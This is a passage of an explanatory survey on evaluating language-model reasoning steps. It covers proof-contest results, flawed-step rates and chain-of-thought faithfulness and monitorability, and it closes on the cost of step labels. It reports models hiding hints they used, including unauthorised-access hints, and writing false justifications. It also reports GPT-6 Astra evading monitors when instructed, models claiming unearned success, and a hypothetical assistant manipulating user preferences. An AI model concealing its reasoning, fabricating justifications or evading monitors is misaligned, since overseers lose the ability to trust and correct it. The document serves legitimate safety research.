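| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

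The original R1, which had solved 79.8% of AIME 2024, earned less than 5% of the points. The top four models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

The judges classified the first failure in each solution as faulty logic, an unproven or false assumption, an approach that was wrong from the start, or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. In one solution, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then treated it as proved for all of them. o3-mini often skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial. The models were generally good at calculation. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success, though in two attempts o3 admitted that it couldn't give a rigorous solution.

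Some failures look like habits from training on final answers. Many models boxed a final result, the usual format for automatic marking, even when the problem asked only for a proof. On problem 5, QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfy the condition but then boxed only the number 2. Models also checked a few small cases and claimed that the pattern held in general, which can be enough when only the final number is marked.

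Lack of rigour doesn't explain all of the low scores. USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, and a model that never finds the key idea can't write a proof. The research group Epoch AI notes that models failed to find even the final answer to problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

Scores on proof contests then rose quickly. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to the data-training company Enterprise DNA, which reports figures from MathArena. A jury of three models graded these proofs, so the marks aren't strictly comparable with those of the 2025 judges. Still, no model scored above 57% in 2025, even when graded by o3-mini, which overrated some solutions about twentyfold. Research problems were harder. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the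 best model in the First Proof test scored 6 out of 10 in June.

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test at IMO 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems under a standard that gives no points if any essential step lacks a proof. The weaker models in the test failed problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs as agents. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system that reached the gold-medal threshold.

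By autumn, MathArena had retired its contests because models had saturated them and might have seen the problems in training. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the research-level tests that replaced them. In one of these, BrokenArXiv, a model is asked to prove a statement that a recent paper refutes. Any claimed proof must therefore contain a faulty step, but the grader doesn't have to find it. A response earns 3 points for identifying the statement as false, 2 for admitting that it failed to prove the statement or that it changed it, 1 for changing the statement without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved the original.

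None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 and responded that it couldn't prove it in the other 91. This is a large change from the confident failures of 2025, but not every leading model shows it. Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.0% on the October edition of ArXivMath, which checks only final answers, but 39.8% on that month's BrokenArXiv, where a model that always declined to give a proof would have scored 66.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 45.7% on the final answers but did better than Gemini on the false statements, with 58.0%.

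### How many right answers contain a flawed step

Published rates of correct answers with flawed reasoning run from about 1% to almost 70%, largely because researchers count different things. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 traces from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and called the reasoning flawed if its score fell below 0.8. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning. The average for GSM8K was 55.4%, several times what DeepMind's annotators had found on the same benchmark in 2022. The models' smaller size may explain part of the gap, but a score below a threshold is also a looser criterion than a major mistake that a human reader can identify.

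*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about a supplied text, found that 49.5% of traces with at least one step that the text didn't support still reached the right answer. In some of these traces, the model used a remembered fact instead of the text, and the fact happened to agree with the answer key. In others, the model made an unsupported claim and then corrected itself. The 49.5% is easy to misread as the share of right answers whose traces contained an unsupported step.

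The most informative measurement for recent leading models is from Yeadon and colleagues, who collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left out multiple-choice and pure recall questions to limit guessing. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. *GRACE* instead reports the share of solutions with an error that still have the right answer, which here was 24 of 107, or 22.4%.

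Most of the 24 errors made no difference to the argument. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were repaired by the model, seven concerned supplementary claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the requested result. Only two solutions, 1.3% of those with right answers, had no valid argument for their answer. One question asked, among other things, whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is added to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason concerned amplitude, not frequency. The other question required counting how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly treated two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, as equal, but its count was right because both are below 14.

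Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the study may have missed some errors. Its reviewers had access to the reference answer, which can make it easier to overlook a subtle mistake in a correct solution. The lead author also had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 solutions. The solutions were numbered write-ups, which may be tidier than a model's raw reasoning.

Automatic counts also miss flawed steps. In *EngTrace* (2025), an arithmetic check and a model judge together caught fewer than half of the flawed steps in engineering solutions that reached the right answer. *EngTrace* also found that solutions with wrong answers contained many of the correct intermediate results, so a wrong answer doesn't mean every earlier step was wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) likewise reports that training on traces that end in a wrong answer can still teach a model useful steps.

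### The argument for evaluating the process

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy alone can't support a claim that a model reasons. They define reasoning as a search in which the system chooses each step based on its current state and stops when that state meets some condition, so the number of steps depends on the problem. Because a model does a limited amount of computation per token, it has to write out intermediate results to carry out a search of arbitrary length. The written trace is therefore the natural place to look for reasoning.

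A model can reach the same answers in two simpler ways. It may have memorized them, such as the name of the fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as proof. Or it may rely on association, which the researchers call comprehension. One test item says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and a model can pick "populated areas" just because it associates the two phrases. Exposure to similar problems can turn a test of reasoning into a test of association. A model that has seen three problems of a type may need to search for a solution to the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by association. The score is the same either way, so a developer can't use it to determine why the model succeeded or what to fix when it fails.

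Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to report whether the steps are valid, meaning correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with each other and the conclusion. They also want evidence that the model relied on those steps. For validity they propose two measures:

step validity rate = average over traces of (valid steps / all steps)

verified solution rate = traces with no invalid step / all traces

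If one trace has ten valid steps out of ten and another has nine out of ten, 95% of the steps are valid but only 50% of the traces are fully valid. Final-answer accuracy alone is the weakest evidence for a claim about reasoning. Publishing the traces without checking them adds a little, and checking their steps adds much more.

The verified solution rate is hard to apply to long traces. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being valid, about 90% of ten-step solutions would pass but only about 37% of hundred-step ones. A trace would also fail if the model made a mistake and later corrected it, as with first-error labels.

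The researchers are right that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model reasoned correctly, but new questions, or old ones with new numbers, can also expose many memorized answers. Nwadike and colleagues themselves recommend generating new problems. For example, the doubling rule for regions of a circle fails when a test includes six points. Checking the steps is most useful when such variants are hard to produce, or when a developer needs to know where the reasoning went wrong.

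### When a faulty step matters

Someone who only needs the answer gains little from removing an error that doesn't affect it, and 22 of the 24 errors in the physics solutions didn't. Checking steps is also less reliable than checking answers. Reviewers disagreed over steps in the main study, as they had in the physics pilot. When the human annotators and a separate review by two language models both identified a first error, they chose the same step only 51.4% of the time. Scoring steps doesn't guarantee better training either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude that process reward models are better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions but haven't outperformed them in reinforcement learning, probably because the process models have had too little training data.

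These objections are strongest where a person or program can check the result easily and completely. DeepMind's researchers give the example of a computer-chip layout. Developers can measure its power consumption and area, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

Correct answers carry much less weight where people need the steps themselves. A proof with a gap in it doesn't establish its theorem, and a pupil who reads that there are two days in a day is taught something false even if the total is correct. Readers often need sources before they can rely on an answer to a factual question. In research there may be no answer key, so the argument is the main evidence for the result. Dekoninck and colleagues call verifying model-written proofs one of the main bottlenecks in using language models for research mathematics. An agent that uses tools can also do damage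 before it delivers a correct report, for instance by deleting the wrong folder.

Sound steps may also help people who only want answers, by showing which answers to trust. DeepMind let its models decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. Errors on the remaining questions fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions and threefold for the one trained on answers. The researchers suggest that more reliable steps made the confidence scores more reliable, though they didn't test this explanation.

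Tests on mathematics problems probably understate the need to check a model's steps. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes a right answer less likely, but in other tasks a bad step can raise the score. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* imagines an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It could raise that total by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action separately, the assistant would gain nothing from the later change in their preferences. An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would miss this manipulation, and would also have missed the ordinary mistakes in the physics solutions.

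## Whether the written steps can be seen and whether they show the real computation

Evaluators need to read a model's reasoning steps to check them, but the developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't allow this. Even when the steps are visible, they may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely the steps reflect the computation behind the answer.

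### What developers show

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it gave several reasons for hiding the raw trace from users. It hoped to monitor the traces for warning signs, such as a model planning to manipulate someone. Such monitoring only works if the model can write freely, so OpenAI decided not to train the trace to follow its content policies or to please users. A trace without such training may contain objectionable material, which the company didn't want to show users. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Rivals can train models to imitate full traces, much as DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller models.

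OpenAI avoided shaping o1's traces in training because it planned to monitor them. Its decision to hide them from outside researchers had more to do with objectionable content and competition. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces has disadvantages. To offset some of them, it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and it showed users a summary written by a model.

Other developers were more open at first. Anthropic displayed the full trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Google did the same with early versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2025, Google switched to summaries and Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense the longer traces of Claude 4. In 2026, OpenAI's monitoring systems read full traces, but the public sees only selected examples, such as those OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

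Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as R1 or the Qwen models, can read every token it writes and record the activity inside the network. Most detailed research on traces therefore uses these models. For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI chose outside models that provide full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from DeepSeek's R1 family, and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot.

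### What an evaluator can learn from a summary

In the earlier example, a model counted the whole numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, miscounted the multiples of 5, and corrected itself three steps later. A summary might read "The model counted the multiples of 3 and of 5, removed the overlap, fixed a miscount and got 47." A reader can tell from this that the method is sound and that the model corrected something, but not which count was wrong, where the error began or whether any later step relied on it.

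The summary reduces the nine steps to one sentence, so a first-error label or an error rate per step no longer has a clear meaning. The model that wrote the summary may also have introduced a false statement, or left out or corrected one that was in the trace. A summary without errors is therefore weak evidence that the trace had none.

The answer is easier to judge because, if it contains a full argument, an evaluator can check that argument without knowing how the model found it. Much of what researchers know about steps in leading commercial models comes from such checks, including the results on olympiad proofs and physics questions. The error rates from these checks are for explanations written for a reader, so they aren't comparable with rates from the raw traces of open models.

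### Anthropic's hint experiment

OpenAI planned to monitor traces on the assumption that they would be faithful. In 2025, Anthropic tested this assumption on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. The researchers gave each model each question both with and without a hint about the answer, checked that the hint influenced the model's choice, and then looked for any mention of it in the trace. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the questions came from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

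The hints took six forms. In one, the prompt attributed the answer to a Stanford professor. In another, the answer appeared in what looked like the question's metadata. In a more worrying form, the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it.

On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint more often than R1, 41% to 19%. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. The models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

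Anthropic suspected that the models had little need for their traces on these questions, and that training on harder problems might make the traces more faithful by making the models rely on them more. To test this, the researchers gave an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more outcome-based reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming problems. The share of traces that mentioned the hint initially rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training.

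In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing a wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the test environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its traces. It often wrote a false justification instead. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that points to fish. The model argues at length that fish increases the risk and never mentions the hint.

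Anthropic notes that the setting was artificial and covered only models from two developers, a few types of hint and multiple-choice questions. The questions may also have been too easy to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down what it relies on.

### Whether leaving out the hint makes a trace unfaithful

A reasoning trace can leave out an influence on the answer without being false. A network performs billions of operations for each token, so any account in prose omits nearly all of them. A hint might only lead the model to examine option C first. If the model then finds a good argument for C and chooses C because of it, a trace that gives the argument but not the hint is still an accurate account of the reasoning that settled the answer. Similarly, if a mathematician proves a conjecture after a colleague guesses that it's true, the proof can be the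 real reason she believes it even if she never mentions the guess.

One way to test this explanation is to change the argument in the trace and let the model continue. If the argument determined the answer, the answer should usually change too, but it should stay the same if the hint acted directly. Counting mentions of the hint can't distinguish these two cases.

The experiment with rewarded wrong answers provides some evidence against the charitable reading. A wrong answer has no sound argument behind it, and in an example Anthropic published, the model switched abruptly from the right option to the hinted one without justification. The charitable reading is more plausible when the hint is correct. The 25% and 39% figures are therefore best read as how often the models disclosed one known influence, not as the share of their traces that were faithful.

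Checking the steps wouldn't reliably reveal the omission either. If the hint is correct, a model can take the answer from it and write a derivation in which every line is true. A step checker would rightly give that derivation full marks, even if the model couldn't have solved the problem without the hint.

### When a model settles on its answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer, rather than the effect of a hint, which is a single influence planted by the experimenter. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. A program cut each trace into steps at line breaks, sentence ends and transition words.

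Li and colleagues applied the logit lens at the end of each step. A language model processes a token through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of the answer the model is forming. The researchers counted the model as committed when the probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.3, then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text.

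agreement = steps where both or neither have reached the answer / all steps

Suppose a trace has ten steps. The model commits to an answer at step 3, but the answer first appears in the text at step 9. Commitment and text agree at steps 1, 2, 9 and 10, so agreement is 40%.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, agreement was 61.9%. The table gives the average and range across the nine models.

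| Benchmark | Type of task | Average agreement | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | Planning | 27.2% | 4.4% | 36.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 51.8% | 12.8% | 91.6% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 61.5% | 52.6% | 73.8% |
| PrOntoQA | Symbolic logic | 67.8% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| BBH Logical Deduction | Ordering objects from clues | 71.8% | 48.6% | 87.1% |
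| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects | Following a series of swaps | 75.4% | 50.8% | 89.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 69.5% | 81.2% |

The researchers examined 168,302 mismatches between commitment and text. In 58.0% of them, the internal reading was already stable and the step hardly changed it. They call these confabulated steps, although they say the steps may do something their measure doesn't detect. In 19.9% of the mismatches, the internal reading shifted a lot with no matching change in whether the text had reached the answer. The categories can overlap.

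Li and colleagues replaced the text of the confabulated steps to test whether the model still needed them. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance variation. This is stronger evidence than their finding that 90.1% of these steps barely moved the internal reading, because they define confabulated steps partly by how little they move it. The result also fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models recheck finished answers many times and seldom change them.

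The exact percentages are less reliable. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model that never finds it can score perfect agreement on that question. This may help explain the high figure for GPQA-Diamond, a hard test for models of this size. To limit the problem, the researchers also analysed right and wrong answers separately. The text also counts as having reached the answer if it mentions the answer, even to reject it.

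On MMLU-Pro, four models had agreement of about 90% and the other five had 25% or less. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were in the high group, but the 14-billion version scored 19.3%. Three sizes of one model family are unlikely to differ so much in how they reason, so the gap may come from the measure itself, which is another reason for caution.

Training on R1's output had no consistent effect on agreement. Agreement in the versions distilled from R1 was about the same as in the original Qwen2.5 models at 7 billion parameters, higher at 14 billion and lower at 32 billion. Agreement also tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more, so a trace can help a model reach its answer without showing when it did so.

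Steps are hard to judge because one written after the model has settled on an answer looks just like one written before. An error in a step written afterward may have no effect on the answer, and a process reward for that step may reinforce text that made no difference. Evaluators cannot directly identify such steps when the trace is hidden, or when it is visible but they have no access to the model's internal activity.

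### Whether the reasoning is in the text

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, uses evidence of this kind to argue that researchers should by default look for reasoning in a model's hidden states, the numbers its layers pass on. Wang considers the text only a partial interface to the reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the written trace is the natural place to look.

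A longer trace usually changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together, so an accuracy gain alone doesn't show which of them matters. Wang proposes ways to test this. If the content of the text matters most, changing an important step should change the answer. If the amount of computation matters most, meaningless tokens should help about as much as real reasoning. If the hidden states matter most, researchers should be able to find the answer in them before it appears in the text, and altering them should alter the reasoning.

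Some evidence supports each. Text clearly affects the answer in systems that force the answer to depend on it, for instance by passing the written steps to a program that computes the result. Meaningless tokens gave no benefit in the 2022 experiment with rows of dots, but Wang cites later work in which they kept much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks. Before a model had written out the relevant reasoning, researchers have predicted from its hidden states whether its answer would be right, which let them stop the model early with little or no loss of accuracy. Others improved reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for a chain of thought.

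Wang finds the case for hidden states the strongest but doesn't consider it settled. Finding an answer in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model uses it, and many experiments that altered those states didn't hold the amount of computation fixed. Wang also accepts that the text can matter more when a task forces the model to write out intermediate results or use tools that others can inspect.

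*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) takes the opposing view, arguing from the structure of the network that long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones have to pass through the text. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. When the model processes a later token, each layer can use the hidden states of earlier tokens only from the layers below it. To send a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it again.

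Suppose a network has 60 layers and each can carry out one operation that depends on the previous result. A problem that needs 600 such operations in sequence takes at least ten passes through the network, so the model has to pass intermediate results through written tokens at least nine times. If a problem needs only 40, the model can solve it before writing anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) calls it lucky that models do this work in natural language.

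This argument is about how many operations depend on earlier ones, not how hard a question seems to people. A GPQA question may be hard because it requires an obscure fact, which a model can recall in a single pass. That may be why Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, although one might expect models to depend more on their traces for those questions. The argument also shows only that the text must contain some intermediate results, not that every sentence contains one or that a reader would recognise it.

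The experiments with inserted errors and paraphrases showed that altering the text affects what models do next, so at least part of the trace contributes to the computation. But when a model can solve a problem in a few passes, much of the trace may only describe a computation that is already finished. Checking the steps reveals least about how the model found the answer on these problems.

### Better base models do more without writing

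How much a model needs to write depends on how much it can do in one pass, which is increasing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studied how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in the trace. Both abilities make it harder to learn about a model from its trace.

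The study found that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress across developers and publishes some of OpenAI's figures.

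Some changes to the network's architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how much a monitor can learn from a trace, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their traces.

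draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with what models can do without written reasoning. The post asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. A correlation alone can't separate perplexity from everything else that improves between one model and the next, but the link is plausible, because the objective of pretraining is to predict the next token in a single pass.

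This trend leaves more gaps in the text that step evaluation relies on. A model that can count the multiples of 3 and 5 internally may just write that the answer is 47. The trace then contains no false step, and a process reward model has almost nothing to score. A similar jump in a proof could be a correct deduction that the model made internally or a lucky guess, and the text would be the same. An evaluator can ask for the missing steps, but the model then writes a new explanation rather than a record of how it got the result.

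### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in the system card that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its chain of thought, is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to avoid detection. These results come largely from tests that included instructions to avoid detection. OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

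OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as one would expect from the argument about long chains.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, before this disclosure, Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper asking developers to report changes of this kind.

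Researchers disagree about the cause. Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, in which a token goes through the same layers several times before the model writes the next one. This allows more dependent operations in each pass. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), Pachocki responded that the computation in current leading models, including Astra, is no more than twice as deep as in GPT-4. In the example above, doubling the depth from 60 to 120 would reduce the minimum from ten passes to five. The model would still have to write intermediate results in the text, but less often.

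Wallstreetcn also published a translation of Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). Raschka, who writes about how language models work, attributes the shorter traces to a better model making fewer mistakes and backtracking less, rather than to recurrent depth or concealment. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded from this that Sol was harder to interpret.

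Shorter traces explain at most part of Astra's drop in monitorability. OpenAI found in 2025 that longer traces are easier to monitor, so some drop would be expected if Astra simply wrote less. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting significantly lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths", so Astra's traces are evidently less informative even when the two models write the same amount.

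In the system card, OpenAI reports how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Six days after publication, the company rewrote this section to emphasise that the measure covers only reasoning that the model puts into words. If the count falls in a later model, that model may be doing less of this reasoning or just writing less of it down. Counts of errors and corrections in a trace have the same ambiguity.

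The UK AI Security Institute, like OpenAI, has found this decline when testing leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on these tests and finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected.

Training may be able to reverse part of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. The quantity they use is mutual information:

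I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

H stands for uncertainty, so the reward is high when reading the trace makes the output much easier to predict. The method doesn't need step labels or a monitor's verdict, so it avoids training against a monitor, which can teach a model to write traces that only look acceptable. The researchers tried it on three models whose traces had become less informative, in one case because training had compressed them. Monitoring improved in all three, and traces and outputs became more consistent with each other.

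However, a trace can predict the output without explaining it. If a model settles on 47 immediately and then writes a page of reasoning that leads to 47, the trace makes the answer easy to predict, even if the reasoning played no part in finding it. Bakker and Anwar report that their training made the trace more relevant to the final answer in models whose traces hadn't deteriorated. That is closer to what a step evaluator needs, but it doesn't identify which steps the answer depends on.

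## Where step labels come from and what they cost

Even when researchers can read a whole trace, they need examples of right and wrong steps to train a model to score them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts generating this data first, before building and using the models. Outcome labels cost almost nothing because a program can compare an answer with an answer key. Steps usually have no key, so the first large datasets relied on paid annotators.

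### PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) describes the best-known set of human step labels, which OpenAI released as PRM800K. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, or nearly eleven labels per solution. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions with one step per line, so the annotators didn't have to decide where a step began.

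Annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Everything else was negative, including steps that were true but unreasonable. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

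One problem in the dataset is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. In one solution, the first two steps state the goal and propose factoring both numbers, and the annotator marked them neutral. The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000, and the annotator marked it negative. The other thirteen steps have no labels. The annotator still spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on the solution, including time spent rating four alternatives to the third step.

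OpenAI had annotators stop at the first negative step partly to save labour. In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, annotators had rated several candidates for every step and written their own when all were bad. They had spent much of their time on solutions whose steps were sensible but made no progress. Stopping early also made it easier to compare step labels with outcome labels. Both give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the position of the first mistake.

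To get more from each label, OpenAI mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from its current PRM, since the PRM's score had to be wrong for at least one step in them. It collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions in roughly this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

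OpenAI required annotators to agree with its researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions before they could join the main phase. This threshold was a minimum for admission, so it doesn't support the inference in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) that up to a quarter of the final labels may be wrong. OpenAI kept checking annotators with hidden test questions and removed those whose work got worse. But it didn't publish an error rate for the finished dataset, so the rate could still be substantial.

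The resulting PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Lightman and colleagues tested it on 500 MATH problems held out from training, with 1,860 solutions to each. The PRM's top-ranked solution had the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

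This comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the ORM was trained on a different set of solutions, roughly ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large PRM instead of annotators to label identical sets of solutions for training smaller models. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. DeepMind's 2022 study had found little difference between the two in final-answer accuracy on grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that study's smaller number of step labels.

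### Human labels for a reasoning model

PRM800K covers short solutions from a model that OpenAI didn't change during the project. Reinforcement learning produces far more text. R1-Zero's training run generated 16 solutions to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps:

32 × 16 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 traces

If an annotator needed ten minutes for each output, labelling them all would take about 887,000 hours, or roughly 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. DeepSeek could pay annotators only 23 cents an hour if it wanted to spend no more on labels than the $202,000 it reports for the reinforcement learning itself. A training step took 69 seconds on average, so about 4,500 people would have to be labelling at all times to keep up.

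Ten minutes is probably too little for the longer traces. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on contest problems, or perhaps 6,600 words. At 250 words a minute, reading that once takes 26 minutes, without checking any of the mathematics.

Instead of labelling every trace, a developer could label a sample, train a PRM on it and use the PRM to score the rest. Labelling one per cent of R1-Zero's traces would take about 8,900 hours at ten minutes each, which a team of fifty could do in a little over a month. But the traces change as the model learns. R1-Zero, for example, began to write "wait" often only late in training, so a PRM trained on early traces would have had few such examples to learn from. The developer would have to keep collecting new labels and retraining the PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the resources needed for retraining as one reason for not using PRMs.

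### Labelling by rollouts

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the annotator with a language model that tries to finish the solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut the solution off after the step and have a model, the completer, write N continuations. A program then checks the final answers. This gives two possible labels:

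hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

soft label = number of continuations that reach the right answer / N

The table applies these formulas to four invented steps with eight rollouts each.

| Step | Right answers in 8 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the rest is easy | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| True, but the rest is too hard for the completer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
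| False, but the completer sometimes notices | 3 | 1 | 0.375 |
| False, and the completer builds on it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard labels of the second and third steps are wrong. The soft labels are no more accurate, since they give the false third step a higher score than the true second one.

Math-Shepherd used a seven-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts per step to label about 440,000 solutions without annotators, nearly six times as many as PRM800K. When choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, a PRM trained on these labels picked a correct one for 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting.

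But a rollout label estimates the chance of success, which depends on the completer as well as on the step. If each continuation succeeds independently with probability p, then

probability of a hard label of 1 = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

A completer that recovers from a false step in only 10% of its continuations will pass that step 57% of the time, and one that recovers in 30% will pass it 94% of the time. In the experiments with inserted errors, most reasoning models recovered almost every time, so they would pass nearly every false step of that kind. On hard problems, completers also commonly fail true steps. A completer that succeeds from a true step only 5% of the time will fail it in about two cases out of three. More rollouts would make the soft label less noisy, but they would only give a more precise estimate of the completer's success rate.

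A more capable completer isn't necessarily a better labeller. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. Those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model had an F1 score of 0.698, while those from a 32-billion-parameter general model had 0.549. In *Beyond the First Error*, two completers labelled the same 1,000 solutions and agreed on only 79% of the steps, with less agreement on solutions with more steps. Whether a step is true doesn't depend on which model continues it, so at least one completer was wrong about each of the other 21%.

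Rollouts also take more computation for long traces, since there are more steps to continue from and each continuation is longer. *Beyond the First Error* used around 23,040 hours on A100 processors to label about a million steps with eight rollouts each, or 83 seconds per step. Its solutions to MATH problems averaged 13 steps. At the same time per step and number of steps per trace, labelling every R1-Zero trace would take about 1.6 million processor-hours, roughly sixteen times what DeepSeek used for the training run. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two projects used different hardware and models, but rollouts on every trace seem unlikely to be a cheap substitute for human labellers.

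### Rollouts, model judges and people compared

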